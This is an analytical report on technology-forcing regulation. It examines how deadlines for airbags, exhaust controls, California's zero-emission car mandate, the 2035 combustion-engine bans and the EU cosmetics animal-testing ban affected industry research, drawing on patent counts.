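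Some carmakers started serious work on airbags. Ford put them in a test fleet in 1971, and GM fitted them to 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year. GM also ordered 100,000 crash sensors from the supplier Eaton and offered airbags as an option on some of its larger 1974 cars.

In October 1971 NHTSA postponed its requirement for passive restraints, such as airbags, until August 1975 and allowed carmakers to use an ignition interlock in the meantime. An interlock stops the engine from starting until the people in the front have fastened their seat belts. Ford preferred it to the airbag. Carmakers challenged the rule in court. In 1972 the judges ruled that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist but had specified its test dummy too vaguely. The agency had to rewrite the test before it could enforce the rule.

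Interlocks appeared on 1974 models, and drivers hated them. *Fortune* magazine complained that "the citizen has to pay to be annoyed". Within about a year Congress abolished the requirement, with the House voting 339 to 49, and ordered the agency to hold public hearings before it required passive restraints. GM's airbags also sold badly, even though a buyer who chose them avoided the interlock. Rothberg puts sales at about 12,000 cars, and Lee and colleagues at 10,000. By 1976 about 60 of these airbags had inflated in use. GM's airbags had also led to four lawsuits, with another ten claims under consideration. One of the lawsuits was for 8.3 million dollars, from a Buick owner who said his airbag had failed to inflate. GM dropped the option and joined the rest of the industry in opposing the rule.

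NHTSA heard more than fifty witnesses over five days in May 1975. Airbag suppliers, insurers and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked for a mandate, and the carmakers argued against one. The Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, proposed another year's delay. His successor ordered passive restraints for cars from the 1982 model year, and the next administration cancelled that order in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. A new rule in 1984 required passive restraints in 10 per cent of 1987 models, 25 per cent of 1988 models, 40 per cent of 1989 models and all cars from 1990. Carmakers could meet it with automatic seat belts instead of airbags. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its American-made cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them the following year. Congress later specifically required airbags in passenger cars built from September 1997.

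NHTSA also paid for research directly. In the early 1970s it commissioned experimental safety vehicles, which far exceeded existing standards in crash tests. Rothberg reports that government auditors faulted the agency for failing to use the results in new safety rules. The prototypes were large family saloons, but buyers were moving to smaller cars. The programme gave manufacturers no reason to adopt the working technology it produced.

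### What the companies patented

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso counted 2,108 American patents on emission control with application dates from 1968 to 1998, and 6,357 on car safety. They searched by keyword and patent class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. The safety total is larger partly because it covers everything from tyres to theft protection. Of the safety patents, 2,342 are for airbags and 1,483 for seat belts.

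Patents on emission control rose steeply in the early 1970s and declined from the middle of the decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, then climbed again as Congress tightened the standards in 1990. To allow for other influences, Lee and colleagues used the cost of compliance and the general level of patenting on cars to estimate how many patents to expect each year. The table shows the actual number divided by that estimate for selected years, so 2 means twice as many patents as expected.

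| Year | Emission control | Airbags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 1973 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 1976 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 1979 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 1984 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1988 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1990 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1993 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 1997 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Airbag patents were well above the expected number in 1971, soon after NHTSA issued its final rule, and fell as the agency put off the deadline. They were lowest in 1983, at less than a tenth of the expected number, two years after the government cancelled the requirement. Emission patents kept rising through the first postponements of the exhaust deadlines. This is roughly what would happen if companies still believed in the exhaust deadlines but had begun to doubt the airbag deadline.

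Lee and colleagues observe that the figures for emission control rise until one to three years before new standards take effect, which they attribute to the long time it takes to design a car. The peak in 1993 fits, because tighter standards began in 1994. The peak in 1976 is harder to explain by the deadlines of 1980 and 1981, because Congress did not set those until August 1977. In 1976 the law still required the full cuts by 1978, so carmakers were more likely working towards that date. The figures may have declined afterwards because the 1977 postponement reduced the pressure on carmakers, or because much of the research was finished. In their companion paper, Lee and colleagues suggest that the industry had already developed three-way converters by the mid-1970s but did not believe it could perfect them in time.

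In the statistical results, higher compliance costs were followed by more safety patents, but not by more emission patents. A 10 per cent rise in the cost of safety equipment was associated with about 3 per cent more safety patents the next year, and about 9 per cent more airbag patents. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the airbag rule encouraged research and the exhaust standards did not, which is nearly the opposite of most accounts.

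Lee and colleagues reply that cost is a poor measure of pressure on emission research. In the 1980s every new car carried expensive exhaust equipment, but the government was not demanding anything better, so high costs coincided with little invention. Cost is also a weak measure for airbags, because carmakers spent almost nothing on fitting them in the early 1970s, when the deadline was close, and a great deal in the 1990s, when airbags were selling well. The link between cost and airbag patents may therefore reflect a growing market more than a deadline.

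A more basic problem is that the calculation can hardly measure the effect of cost. It covers 31 years of emission patents but adjusts separately for 28 of them, which absorbs whatever was unusual about each of those years and leaves only 1970, 1983 and 1998 to show whether cost made a difference. The safety calculation adjusts separately for 34 of the 36 years from 1965 to 2000. The contrast between the two results therefore deserves little weight. The values in the table depend on the same few years, so they are a rough guide at best, though the plain counts also rise in the 1970s, fall in the 1980s and rise again in the 1990s.

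The companion paper handles this better by grouping the years into seven periods. It finds that higher costs were associated with more emission patents from both carmakers and suppliers in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress had just set much stricter standards. The evidence is still thin, because each period contains only four or five yearly cost figures, and Lee and colleagues had to assume that the equipment cost the same throughout 1970–72. The journal version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), also concludes that carmakers and suppliers innovated under the standards, and adds that the rules made American firms more inventive than foreign ones for a time. Foreign firms that sold cars in the United States had to meet the same standards, so they cannot serve as an unregulated comparison group.

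van Benthen, an economist at the Wharton School, concludes that without government involvement these innovations would probably have come much more slowly or not at all. For exhaust controls that is plausible, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. The timing of the patents supports it, but the counts alone cannot show how much later the converter would have arrived.

### Why airbags took so much longer

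Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the exhaust and airbag rules had different outcomes because of politics and how each agency carried out its rule, not because airbags were more complex or expensive. In earlier work they emphasised who could grant a delay. Congress had written the exhaust limits and dates into the law, so a carmaker that wanted a long postponement had to persuade Congress to pass another law. NHTSA had written the airbag rule itself and could change it. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from lobbying NHTSA than the EPA.

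This explanation needs some qualification because the EPA also granted delays. But it could suspend the standards for only a year at a time, after a hearing, and had to set interim limits for that year. After it postponed the exhaust deadline in 1973, most carmakers still needed converters to meet the interim standard. When NHTSA postponed its deadline in 1971, it allowed carmakers to install seat belts and an interlock instead, so they could comply without doing any work on airbags. The interim requirements may have mattered as much as who granted the delay.

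The available cost figures are consistent with Gerard and Lave. Rothberg reports estimates of $100 to $348 for an airbag system in the mid-1970s. The EPA later put the cost of cutting exhaust emissions by 90 per cent at about $746 a car. General prices roughly doubled between the two estimates, so airbags were probably no more expensive than the exhaust controls and may have been much cheaper.

The airbag's technical complexity is harder to dismiss as a reason for delay. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box" and take the first airbags on sale as proof that the problem was solved. A converter that loses some of its efficiency lets out more pollution, but nobody can trace an illness to that car. If an airbag fails or inflates at the wrong moment, it can kill or injure someone, which creates a clear case against the manufacturer. GM faced lawsuits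 after only about 60 inflations. That risk gave a cautious company a reason to wait for more testing, whatever it thought of the regulator. However, carmakers adopted airbags in the 1980s even though the risk of lawsuits remained.

NHTSA could also give up its rule more easily than the EPA could, which made regulatory hold-up more likely for airbags. NHTSA's own analyses showed that a lap and shoulder belt, when worn, was at least as safe as an airbag, more reliable and better value. An official who postponed the airbag rule could therefore say that drivers already had good protection and only needed to use it. The EPA had no comparable alternative, because adjusting the engine could not deliver the full cuts in exhaust emissions.

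Drivers' reactions reinforced the difference. Most owners could ignore the catalytic converter under their car, apart from having to buy unleaded petrol. The seat-belt interlock annoyed them every time they started the engine, and it turned Congress against mandatory restraints, including airbags.

Customer demand may also explain why airbags eventually succeeded. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Graham, based partly on interviews, which attributes carmakers' decision to install airbags in the late 1980s mainly to buyers' growing willingness to pay for safety. This is plausible, since airbags protect the person who buys the car. But the 1984 rule, which carmakers could meet with either automatic belts or airbags, was taking effect in the same years. The rule could explain why every car had some kind of passive restraint by 1990, while buyers' demand helps explain why so many manufacturers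 chose airbags, the more expensive option.

Gerard and Lave's argument explains adoption better than it explains research, because the airbag deadline did get research started. Rothberg thought otherwise in 1976, writing that NHTSA had "naively" expected its rule to speed up the technology. Yet he also reported that carmakers, and especially airbag suppliers, had put great effort into perfecting the device. The rise in patents around 1971, Ford's test fleet and GM's order for 100,000 sensors are further evidence that the deadline prompted research. Carmakers largely stopped this work when the deadline moved, and returned to airbags about fifteen years later.

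### Passing the test

Both rules judged cars by a test, and a car could pass without achieving what lawmakers wanted. Manufacturers met the airbag standard honestly, but its test used a dummy the size of an average man and left out some of the people airbags were supposed to protect. Rothberg's 1976 list of unsolved problems already included the danger to a child sitting or standing out of position. Airbags later killed and injured children and small adults, and in 1998 Congress ordered a new generation designed to protect people of all sizes.

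Volkswagen cheated on its emissions tests. As van Benthen explains, no affordable technology can accurately measure the pollution from every individual car, so governments set a limit per mile for new vehicles and check it under controlled conditions. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test by its fixed pattern of speeds and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Regulators call such software a defeat device. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing it in about 480,000 cars sold in the United States, some of which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

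The standards had made this kind of cheating possible. Three-way converters needed electronic engine control, and by the 1990s a central computer managed combustion continuously. Engineers could therefore program a car to reduce emissions at some times and not others. Johnson points out that the technologies for reducing nitrogen oxides tend to make a car less powerful or less economical. She interprets the software as a decision by Volkswagen to put what it thought its customers wanted ahead of the legal limit.

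The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in Volkswagen cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

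## Sales targets for zero-emission cars and bans on combustion engines

Catalytic converters made each car cleaner, but in the late 1980s California's air still failed federal standards. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required each of the largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2 per cent of its new sales in the state from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003. CARB dropped the first two targets in 1996 and later weakened the third. Carmakers had already begun research by then, so the mandate offers some evidence of what happens to research when a government withdraws a deadline.

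### The 1990 mandate

The mandate applied to companies that sold at least 35,000 vehicles a year in California: Chrysler, Ford, GM, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota. It did not specify a technology, but in 1990 only a battery-powered car could meet it. In *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate*, which CARB commissioned, Burke, Kurani and Kenney (2000) write that most electric cars of the time had a range and acceleration that buyers would clearly reject. Carmakers said that such cars were impractical and that the technology would take many years to develop.

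Carmakers also had a commercial reason to dislike battery cars. A battery wears out sooner than an electric motor, so a car might need several batteries over its life. Eisler (2021), in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*, points out that much of the profit would therefore go to battery makers.

GM's research helped to convince CARB that the goal was feasible. After winning a 1987 solar car race across Australia, GM's team built a battery-powered two-seater called the Impact. The company's chairman showed it in Los Angeles in January 1990 and called it "producible". Many accounts treat the Impact as the immediate cause of the mandate. That would make the mandate an example of the ratchet effect in Puller's model, where a firm's invention leads the regulator to tighten the rule. In the 1980s CARB had based exhaust limits on what suppliers said carmakers could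 achieve in three to five years. The 1990 mandate gave carmakers eight years to meet the first target, but with a technology much further from the market.

Research still increased quickly. In 1991 Chrysler, Ford and GM formed the United States Advanced Battery Consortium with the federal Department of Energy. Its budget up to 1995 was about 230 million dollars, roughly half of it from the government. In 1992, 55 lead-acid battery companies formed their own consortium to improve lead-acid batteries, the type that starts a petrol car. Yearly funding for joint government and industry programmes on electric vehicles rose from 18 million dollars in 1990 to 100 million in 2000.

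Pooled research can make it easier for an industry to wait, but this consortium paid outside battery developers, who wanted a market for their products. The developers told CARB's advisers in 1995 that the mandate had been crucial in attracting investors.

### How CARB withdrew the early targets

CARB had to review the mandate every two years, which gave carmakers regular opportunities to ask for more time. For the 1995 review, it convened a panel of battery experts, who found that lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be available but would not offer the range and performance buyers wanted at a price they would pay. According to Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, the panel thought two better types, nickel-metal-hydride and lithium-ion, would not be ready for another 15 years.

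That estimate was about right for lithium-ion, since battery cars began to sell in significant numbers only after 2010. It looks too cautious for nickel-metal-hydride. In January 1996 Toyota announced a California trial of electric cars with nickel-metal-hydride batteries, though it expected to lose money on each car.

Early in 1996 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) removed the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 per cent target for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to meet stricter emission standards, continue battery research and put some electric cars on the road. Eisler gives the number of cars as 1,800 between 1998 and 2000, while CARB's *Secondary Benefits of the Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (2000) gives it as up to 3,750.

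CARB then relaxed the remaining target. In November 1998 it let some cars with measurable exhaust earn partial credit towards the 10 per cent, as *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program* (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999) describes. A second battery panel reported in 2000 that batteries were still far too expensive and that carmakers were turning to hybrids, which combine an engine with an electric motor. In 2001 CARB reduced the share of sales that had to be fully zero-emission and gave hybrids a larger role, so carmakers could meet much of the requirement with cars that still burned petrol.

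### What GM and Toyota did with their research

A small company called Ovonic, which had developed a nickel-metal-hydride battery for consumer electronics, won the battery consortium's first grant in 1992. In January 1994 an Impact with one of Ovonic's prototype batteries ran more than 200 miles on a single charge, much further than it could have gone on a lead-acid battery.

Eisler argues that GM then used Ovonic's technology to fight the mandate. In February 1994 a GM executive presented a plan to use the Impact to test hybrids and later fuel cells, which generate electricity from hydrogen. GM also formed a joint company with Ovonic to make the batteries, keeping 60 per cent of the shares and control of production. Eisler says GM intended to build a few sophisticated but costly cars to persuade regulators that battery cars could not be profitable. GM sold its share of the battery company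 to the oil company Texaco in 2000 and stopped making the Impact, by then called the EV-1.

In Yao's model, an industry gets a weaker rule by doing too little research. If Eisler is right, GM did a good deal of research and then used the expensive result as an argument against the rule. But Eisler relies heavily on the papers of Ovonic's founder, Stanford Ovshinsky, and of Robert Stempel, whom GM had removed as chief executive in 1992 and who later chaired Ovonic's parent company. Both men had reason to blame GM. The batteries were also so expensive that a company with no wish to defeat the mandate might have hesitated too. Ovonic charged about 6,000 dollars per kilowatt-hour for its prototypes, and the consortium's target was 150. By mid-1995 GM doubted that the first production batteries would cost as little as 500 dollars per kilowatt-hour, or 15,000 dollars for a car.

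Toyota began planning an efficient car for the next century in September 1993. Late in 1994, an executive decided that the car must be twice as efficient as the best petrol models, which only a hybrid could achieve. Toyota's supplier, Matsushita, built the battery from small cells that it already made for consumer electronics, partly because Ovonic claimed patents on the larger batteries designed for electric cars. The two companies went to court over those patents in 1996. CARB's mandate had made the patents more valuable, so it may have unintentionally helped push Toyota towards hybrids.

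The hybrid, called the Prius, went into production in December 1997. Toyota was responding to the mandate, but also to American fuel-economy rules and a new federal programme to help Detroit build efficient cars. The company brought the launch forward by a year to coincide with the signing of the Kyoto climate treaty, so the final speed-up was due to a deadline it had set itself.

The mandate also prompted research on petrol engines. CARB had calculated that power stations in the Los Angeles area would emit 0.004 grams of hydrocarbons and 0.02 grams of nitrogen oxides to charge an electric car for each mile driven. Burke and colleagues report that carmakers realised a petrol car that clean would weaken the case for electric ones. The carmakers developed much cleaner petrol engines, partly to show that the mandate was unnecessary.

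### Whether research fell when the date moved

Burke and colleagues searched American patents for the phrase "electric vehicle". The patent office granted 20 such patents in 1980 and six in 1991. The number rose by about 20 a year from 1992, and by 1998 it was more than six times the 1980 figure, while patents of all kinds had little more than doubled. The number of electric vehicle patents fell sharply in 1999.

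At the time, patent examiners took roughly two years per application, so most patents granted in 1999 were probably applied for in about 1997, the year after CARB dropped the early targets. The timing fits a fall in research after the withdrawal, but a single year is weak evidence. Vergis and Mehta later searched patent titles for the same phrase and found that patenting stayed strong from 2000 to 2010, peaking at 94 patents in 2010.

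Vergis and Mehta describe a study by van den Hoed which found that patents on battery cars began to taper off in the late 1990s, while patents on hybrids and fuel-cell cars kept rising. Federal spending also shifted toward hybrids. The battery consortium's budget for 1995 to 2000 was about 250 million dollars, roughly the same per year as before, but by 1999 the Department of Energy was spending 13 million dollars a year on batteries for hybrids and 6 million on batteries for fully electric cars.

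Research on electric vehicles continued after the withdrawal, but it shifted from battery cars toward hybrids and fuel cells. It is hard to say how much of that shift the withdrawal caused. Carmakers had promised to continue battery research in exchange for the withdrawal, and they still faced a target for 2003. The success of the Prius and the credits for hybrids gave them other reasons to shift.

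The theory of deadlines predicts that small suppliers will suffer most when a regulator relaxes a deadline. Some companies that had planned to supply electric cars switched to electric bicycles or other slow vehicles when the market grew more slowly than expected. Vergis and Mehta also report that repeated changes to the mandate made investment fluctuate, and that some companies had invested too much because they expected the original rule to last. These findings fit the prediction, though high battery costs would have hurt many of these suppliers even if CARB had kept its targets.

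*Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) compared carmakers' patents, sales and lobbying from 1990 to 2013. Over time, carmakers moved from protecting the value of their existing business towards creating value from new technology, so the weakening of the mandate did not lead them to retreat permanently.

Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, examined the 21 largest carmakers between 1991 and 2013. They concluded that patents can help evaluate a technology-forcing rule before products reach the market, provided researchers look at the industry worldwide. The worldwide scope matters because other governments were also encouraging electric cars. In France, for instance, the state electricity company, carmakers and public laboratories pledged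 around 1990 to work towards putting 100,000 of them on the road.

### Overreach or a slow success

Some people regard California's zero-emission vehicle mandate as a failure, while others credit it with starting a revolution in clean cars (Sperling and Collantes, 2008, *The Origin of California's Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate*).

Critics say that CARB demanded too much too soon. Hart writes that the state had to scale the mandate back because carmakers could not comply at a reasonable cost. *Driving Emissions to Zero* (Dixon, Porche and Kulick, 2002) calculated that battery cars were a very expensive way to cut pollution, measured per ton, and that the cost was unlikely to become reasonable soon. *Innovation in disruptive regulatory environments* (Pilkington and Dyerson, 2006) concluded from patents that regulation is less likely to succeed when it demands radical technology, and that such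 technology needs a protected market.

The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) went further, saying that the mandate had done little to make private companies improve the cost or performance of battery cars. It blamed CARB for tying the rule to one very advanced technology, and thought that later changes to the rule might have slowed innovation by making demand uncertain. If the technology was too far off, CARB should have set a later date or a broader target, but if uncertainty slowed innovation, it should have kept its existing targets.

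Burke and colleagues argue that the mandate succeeded indirectly, because carmakers would probably not have developed hybrids, fuel-cell cars and very clean petrol cars in the 1990s without it. Their main evidence is that this work followed the mandate, which proves little by itself, especially since GM had started on the Impact before the mandate. Bedsworth and Taylor agree in *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (PPIC, 2007) that the mandate helped bring thousands of extremely clean cars to California, though not by the means its creators intended. Another expert panel reported in 2007 that hybrids were helping future battery cars by improving batteries and electric motors.

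The two views are compatible if the mandate failed to produce affordable battery cars by its deadline but sped up work that proved useful later. It is harder to tell how much of that work would have happened anyway, because laptops and mobile phones created a large market for better batteries independently of California's mandate. The first Prius used cells from consumer electronics, and so did the first Tesla, in 2008. The mandate more plausibly contributed to technology that only vehicles need, such as large battery packs and the electronics that manage them.

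Patent citations could help show whether the mandate contributed to later battery-car technology. If it did, patents on the battery cars of the 2010s should cite work from the 1990s unusually often, particularly work by the seven companies the mandate covered. If consumer electronics mattered more, those patents should cite electronics firms instead.

Researchers could also compare companies just above and below the threshold of 35,000 sales. The comparison would be imperfect, because exempt companies could still sell electric cars and earn credits to sell to companies above the threshold. Company budgets from 1995 to 1997 would show whether managers cut battery projects because the date had moved or because costs had stayed high.

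CARB's own records may not help much. In 2021 the state auditor criticised the agency for doing too little to measure what each of its transport programmes achieved, according to Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution?* (2023).

### The 2035 dates

By the early 2020s electric cars were on sale in large numbers, and governments had begun to set dates for ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars. In 2022 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted a rule that required zero-emission cars to make up 35 per cent of new sales in the 2026 model year, 68 per cent in 2030 and all of them in 2035. Carmakers could meet up to a fifth of the requirement with plug-in hybrids, which can charge from the mains but also burn petrol.

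California needs a federal waiver to set its own vehicle standards, which makes its deadlines less credible than those of a national government. The EPA granted the waiver in December 2024, but Congress voted to revoke it in May 2025, and President Trump signed the revocation on 12 June. The same day, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order reaffirming the state's goal of speeding up the change to zero-emission vehicles, but such an order cannot replace the lost authority to require sales.

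In 2023 the European Union adopted a law requiring new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring a 90 per cent cut from 2021 levels instead. Manufacturers would offset the remaining emissions by using low-carbon steel and cleaner fuels, and could still sell some combustion-engine cars and plug-in hybrids after 2035. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member governments.

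The British government announced in 2020 that it would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2030. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed the date to 2035 in September 2023, and in 2025 a new government restored the 2030 date while allowing hybrids for another five years. These changes are of limited use as a natural experiment, even though they were made for largely political reasons, because Sunak left in place a separate set of yearly sales quotas. The quotas took effect in 2024 and required zero-emission cars to reach 80 per cent of sales by 2030. A manufacturer planning around them therefore had almost as much reason to develop electric cars as before the postponement.

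*Driving Innovation* (Zhang and Popp, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how such targets affect research. It examines patents on electric vehicles and batteries by more than 4,000 firms in 19 countries from 2010 to 2021. Targets for adopting electric vehicles significantly increased patenting, as did fuel-economy standards, financial incentives and public research spending. Long-term targets also strengthened the effect of standards and public research but weakened the effect of short-term price signals, perhaps because a firm that expects a large market in ten years cares less about this year's petrol price or subsidy.

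The study supports the idea that a distant date can encourage research, but removing the date may not reverse the effect. A company that has already built laboratories and hired battery engineers may keep them. The study's data also end before the reversals in Britain, California and Europe. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so patent counts will be slow to show the effects of the most recent reversals. Applications from just after Congress's vote will become public only at the end of 2026.

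Subsidies will complicate any such comparison. *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, a study of the global car industry from 2008 to 2023, found that nearly half of all industrial policies in its data targeted electric vehicles by 2022, up from almost none in 2008. It associates a large increase (one standard deviation) in a country's support over five years with about 4 per cent more patent applications on electric vehicles. Governments often set sales targets and pay subsidies at the same time, and they may withdraw them together. Researchers at UC Davis (2025) list the end of federal tax credits for buyers alongside the loss of California's waiver. If American research on electric cars falls after 2025, either the lost subsidies or the lost deadline could explain the fall.

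Because of Chinese competition, a Western carmaker that sells worldwide could lose customers if it cuts its research now, even if every 2035 ban is dropped. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Electric Vehicle and Battery Industries?* (2024) cites an estimate that Chinese electric-car companies develop and release new models 30 per cent faster than established carmakers. Carmakers risked little by slowing down when CARB relented in 1996, because no rival was then selling electric cars in large numbers.

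## The European ban on cosmetics tested on animals

Cosmetics companies in the European Union faced a deadline for replacing the animal tests they had used to show that new ingredients would not cause allergies, cancer or birth defects. Legislators had decided to stop the sale of products that depended on such tests, so the companies needed another way to establish safety if they were to keep introducing new ingredients. This task was closer to devising tests for AI systems than to developing electric cars or a new coolant, because carmakers already know how to check that electric cars work, and the makers of CFC substitutes could use established rat studies.

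The EU has two bans. The testing ban forbids animal tests for cosmetics inside the EU. The marketing ban forbids the sale of a cosmetic if the company used new animal tests to meet the cosmetics law, wherever the tests took place. The marketing ban gives companies more reason to research alternatives to animal tests, because they can avoid the testing ban by testing abroad.

### Three postponements and two fixed dates

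Legislators first adopted a marketing ban in 1993, to start on 1 January 1998. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013) acknowledges that legislators had no scientific estimate of when alternatives would be ready. The European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM), the EU laboratory that checks new tests, was set up only in 1992 and had not yet approved any. The 1993 law also required the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a delay of at least two years if alternatives were not ready, so a company risked little by waiting. The Commission postponed the ban to June 2000, and then to June 2002.

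In February 2003 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, postponed the ban a third time but set firmer dates. Testing of finished products had to end in September 2004 and testing of ingredients in March 2009. The marketing ban also began in March 2009, except for the tests that were hardest to replace, which it covered from 11 March 2013. The Commission had wanted the ban on testing ingredients to wait for alternatives. Parliament and the Council refused and also took away the Commission's power to postpone the dates by itself, so any further delay would need a new law, as with the American exhaust limits but not the airbag rule. France challenged the 2003 law in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled the case inadmissible.

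The law still gave companies some reason to hope for a delay. If replacements for the hardest tests were not ready by 2013, the Commission had to report this and propose legislation. In 2011 it reported that the replacements would not be ready in time. The industry, the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety and authorities in seven countries, including France and Germany, wanted more time. Animal welfare groups and the authorities in Austria and Sweden opposed any change.

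On the day of the deadline, the Commission rejected both another postponement and exemptions for new ingredients with significant benefits. According to its *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013), Parliament and the Council had not made the date depend on alternatives being available, and moving it could "seriously diminish determination" to develop them. The Commission also argued that exemptions would mainly help large companies, which could afford to gather the evidence needed.

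The Commission could avoid regulatory hold-up because enforcing the ban did not leave shops without cosmetics. Companies could still use the results of animal tests done before the deadline, and about 90 per cent of cosmetic ingredients were also used in other products, such as food or medicines, so data from those industries were often available. The Commission estimated that a large manufacturer with 2,000 ingredients introduced about 80 new ones a year. The ban might deprive it of the eight that were new to every industry and, at worst, another 21 to 36 that were new only to cosmetics. Because enforcement caused little disruption, the deadline was more credible, but companies that had done no research also had less to lose.

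### Easy and hard tests

The simplest tests check whether a chemical damages the part of the body it touches. To find out whether a chemical irritates or burns the skin, laboratories used to apply it to a rabbit. They can now grow a thin layer of human skin cells, apply the chemical and measure how many cells survive.

Before a regulator accepts such a method, scientists have to validate it. *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines* (2025) defines validation as establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. Usually several laboratories try the method on the same chemicals to check that their results agree and are correct. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then decides whether to publish the method as a guideline, and members accept one another's results from guideline tests. Experts agreed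 on the principles of validation only in 1996, so legislators chose the 1998 deadline before there was a settled standard for new tests to meet.

Skin sensitisation, the process by which a person becomes allergic to a chemical, is harder to test because it involves the immune system. The chemical first binds to proteins in the skin. Skin cells then react, immune cells carry the signal to the lymph nodes, and other immune cells multiply there. The usual animal test measured this last step in mice. Scientists developed separate laboratory tests for the first three steps, but none was enough on its own.

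Repeated-dose toxicity is the harm a chemical does when someone uses it every day for months or years. The chemical might damage any organ, and the liver may turn it into something more poisonous. Cells in a dish do not reproduce all of these effects. Reproductive toxicity covers harm to fertility and to a developing child, so a test has to account for the parents' bodies and every stage of the child's growth. Toxicokinetics is the study of how much of a chemical enters the body, where it goes and how fast it leaves. It can help scientists relate the dose that harms cells in a dish to the amount of cream a person might safely use.

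The table shows how far validated methods could replace the animal tests when each marketing ban took effect, and what came later.

| Type of test | Ban | At the deadline | Later progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin corrosion | 2009 | Replaced; OECD guidelines in 2004 | Further versions |
| Skin irritation | 2009 | Validated in 2007 | OECD guideline in 2010 |
| Absorption through skin; reaction to light | 2009 | Replaced; OECD guidelines in 2004 | Further guidance |
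| Eye irritation | 2009 | Partial methods, mainly for severe irritants | Human tissue test in 2015; combined methods in 2022 |
| Damage to genes | 2009 | Cell tests with many false alarms | Improved tests, but no full replacement |
| Poisoning by a single dose | 2009 | No full replacement | Partial cell and computer methods |
| Skin sensitisation | 2013 | Methods still under review | Single tests in 2015 and 2016; combined method in 2021 |
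| Cancer | 2013 | Partial cell tests | No full replacement |
| Toxicokinetics | 2013 | Partial methods | Better computer models, but no full replacement |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | 2013 | No replacement | No full replacement by 2026 |
| Reproductive toxicity | 2013 | No full replacement | No full replacement by 2026 |

Legislators set two deadlines, sorting the tests roughly by difficulty, but the four extra years brought little progress on replacing the hardest ones. For the 2011 review, the Commission asked 39 experts how long full replacement would take. In *Alternative (Non-Animal) Methods for Cosmetics Testing*, Adler, Basketter and colleagues (2011) estimated at least seven to nine years for skin sensitisation. They expected the missing models for toxicokinetics, such as those for absorption through the lungs, to take five to seven years, and combining them into a replacement to take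 longer. They could give no date for repeated-dose toxicity, cancer or reproductive toxicity.

The experts' forecast for skin sensitisation was about right, although some animal welfare groups had thought the experts too cautious. The Commission expected the science to be ready between 2017 and 2019, and validation and acceptance to take another three to six years. The OECD accepted a combined method in 2021. One version uses the tests for the first three steps and takes the result that at least two of them give. In the OECD's comparison with human data, this version did at least as well as the mouse test at separating chemicals that cause allergies from those that do not. Adler and colleagues had warned that this separation alone would not show how much of a sensitiser a person could safely use.

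### Whether the dates sped up the research

The Commission's main evidence is the number of methods validated, which rose from 6 between 1998 and 2002 to 13 between 2003 and 2009, after legislators set the current deadlines. It calls this a great increase, but the later period is two years longer. The yearly rate rose from 1.2 to about 1.9.

Even that rise may be partly due to other causes. Validation takes years, so laboratories had probably begun work on some of the 13 methods before 2003. ECVAM was young and may have become faster with practice. In 2006 the EU adopted REACH, its general law on chemicals, which requires companies to supply safety data on thousands of substances but allows animal testing only as a last resort. This gave the wider chemical industry a reason to want new methods too.

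Some of the research began before any European deadline. In 1980 American campaigners criticized the cosmetics company Revlon for testing products in rabbits' eyes. Revlon responded by giving $750,000 for research on alternatives, and the industry's trade association helped pay for a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, which opened in 1981. The French company L'Oréal was already working on laboratory-grown skin. Fear of losing customers would probably have kept some of this work going without a ban.

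The history of the skin sensitisation tests is better evidence that the deadline had an effect. Cosmetics and fragrance companies developed all three tests in the combined method. Procter & Gamble published the first in 2004, the Japanese companies Kao and Shiseido the second in 2006, and the Swiss fragrance maker Givaudan the third in 2010. All four companies sold in Europe and faced the 2013 ban. Procter & Gamble must have started before the 2003 law or very soon after, but the law may have encouraged the companies to carry the work through to validation.

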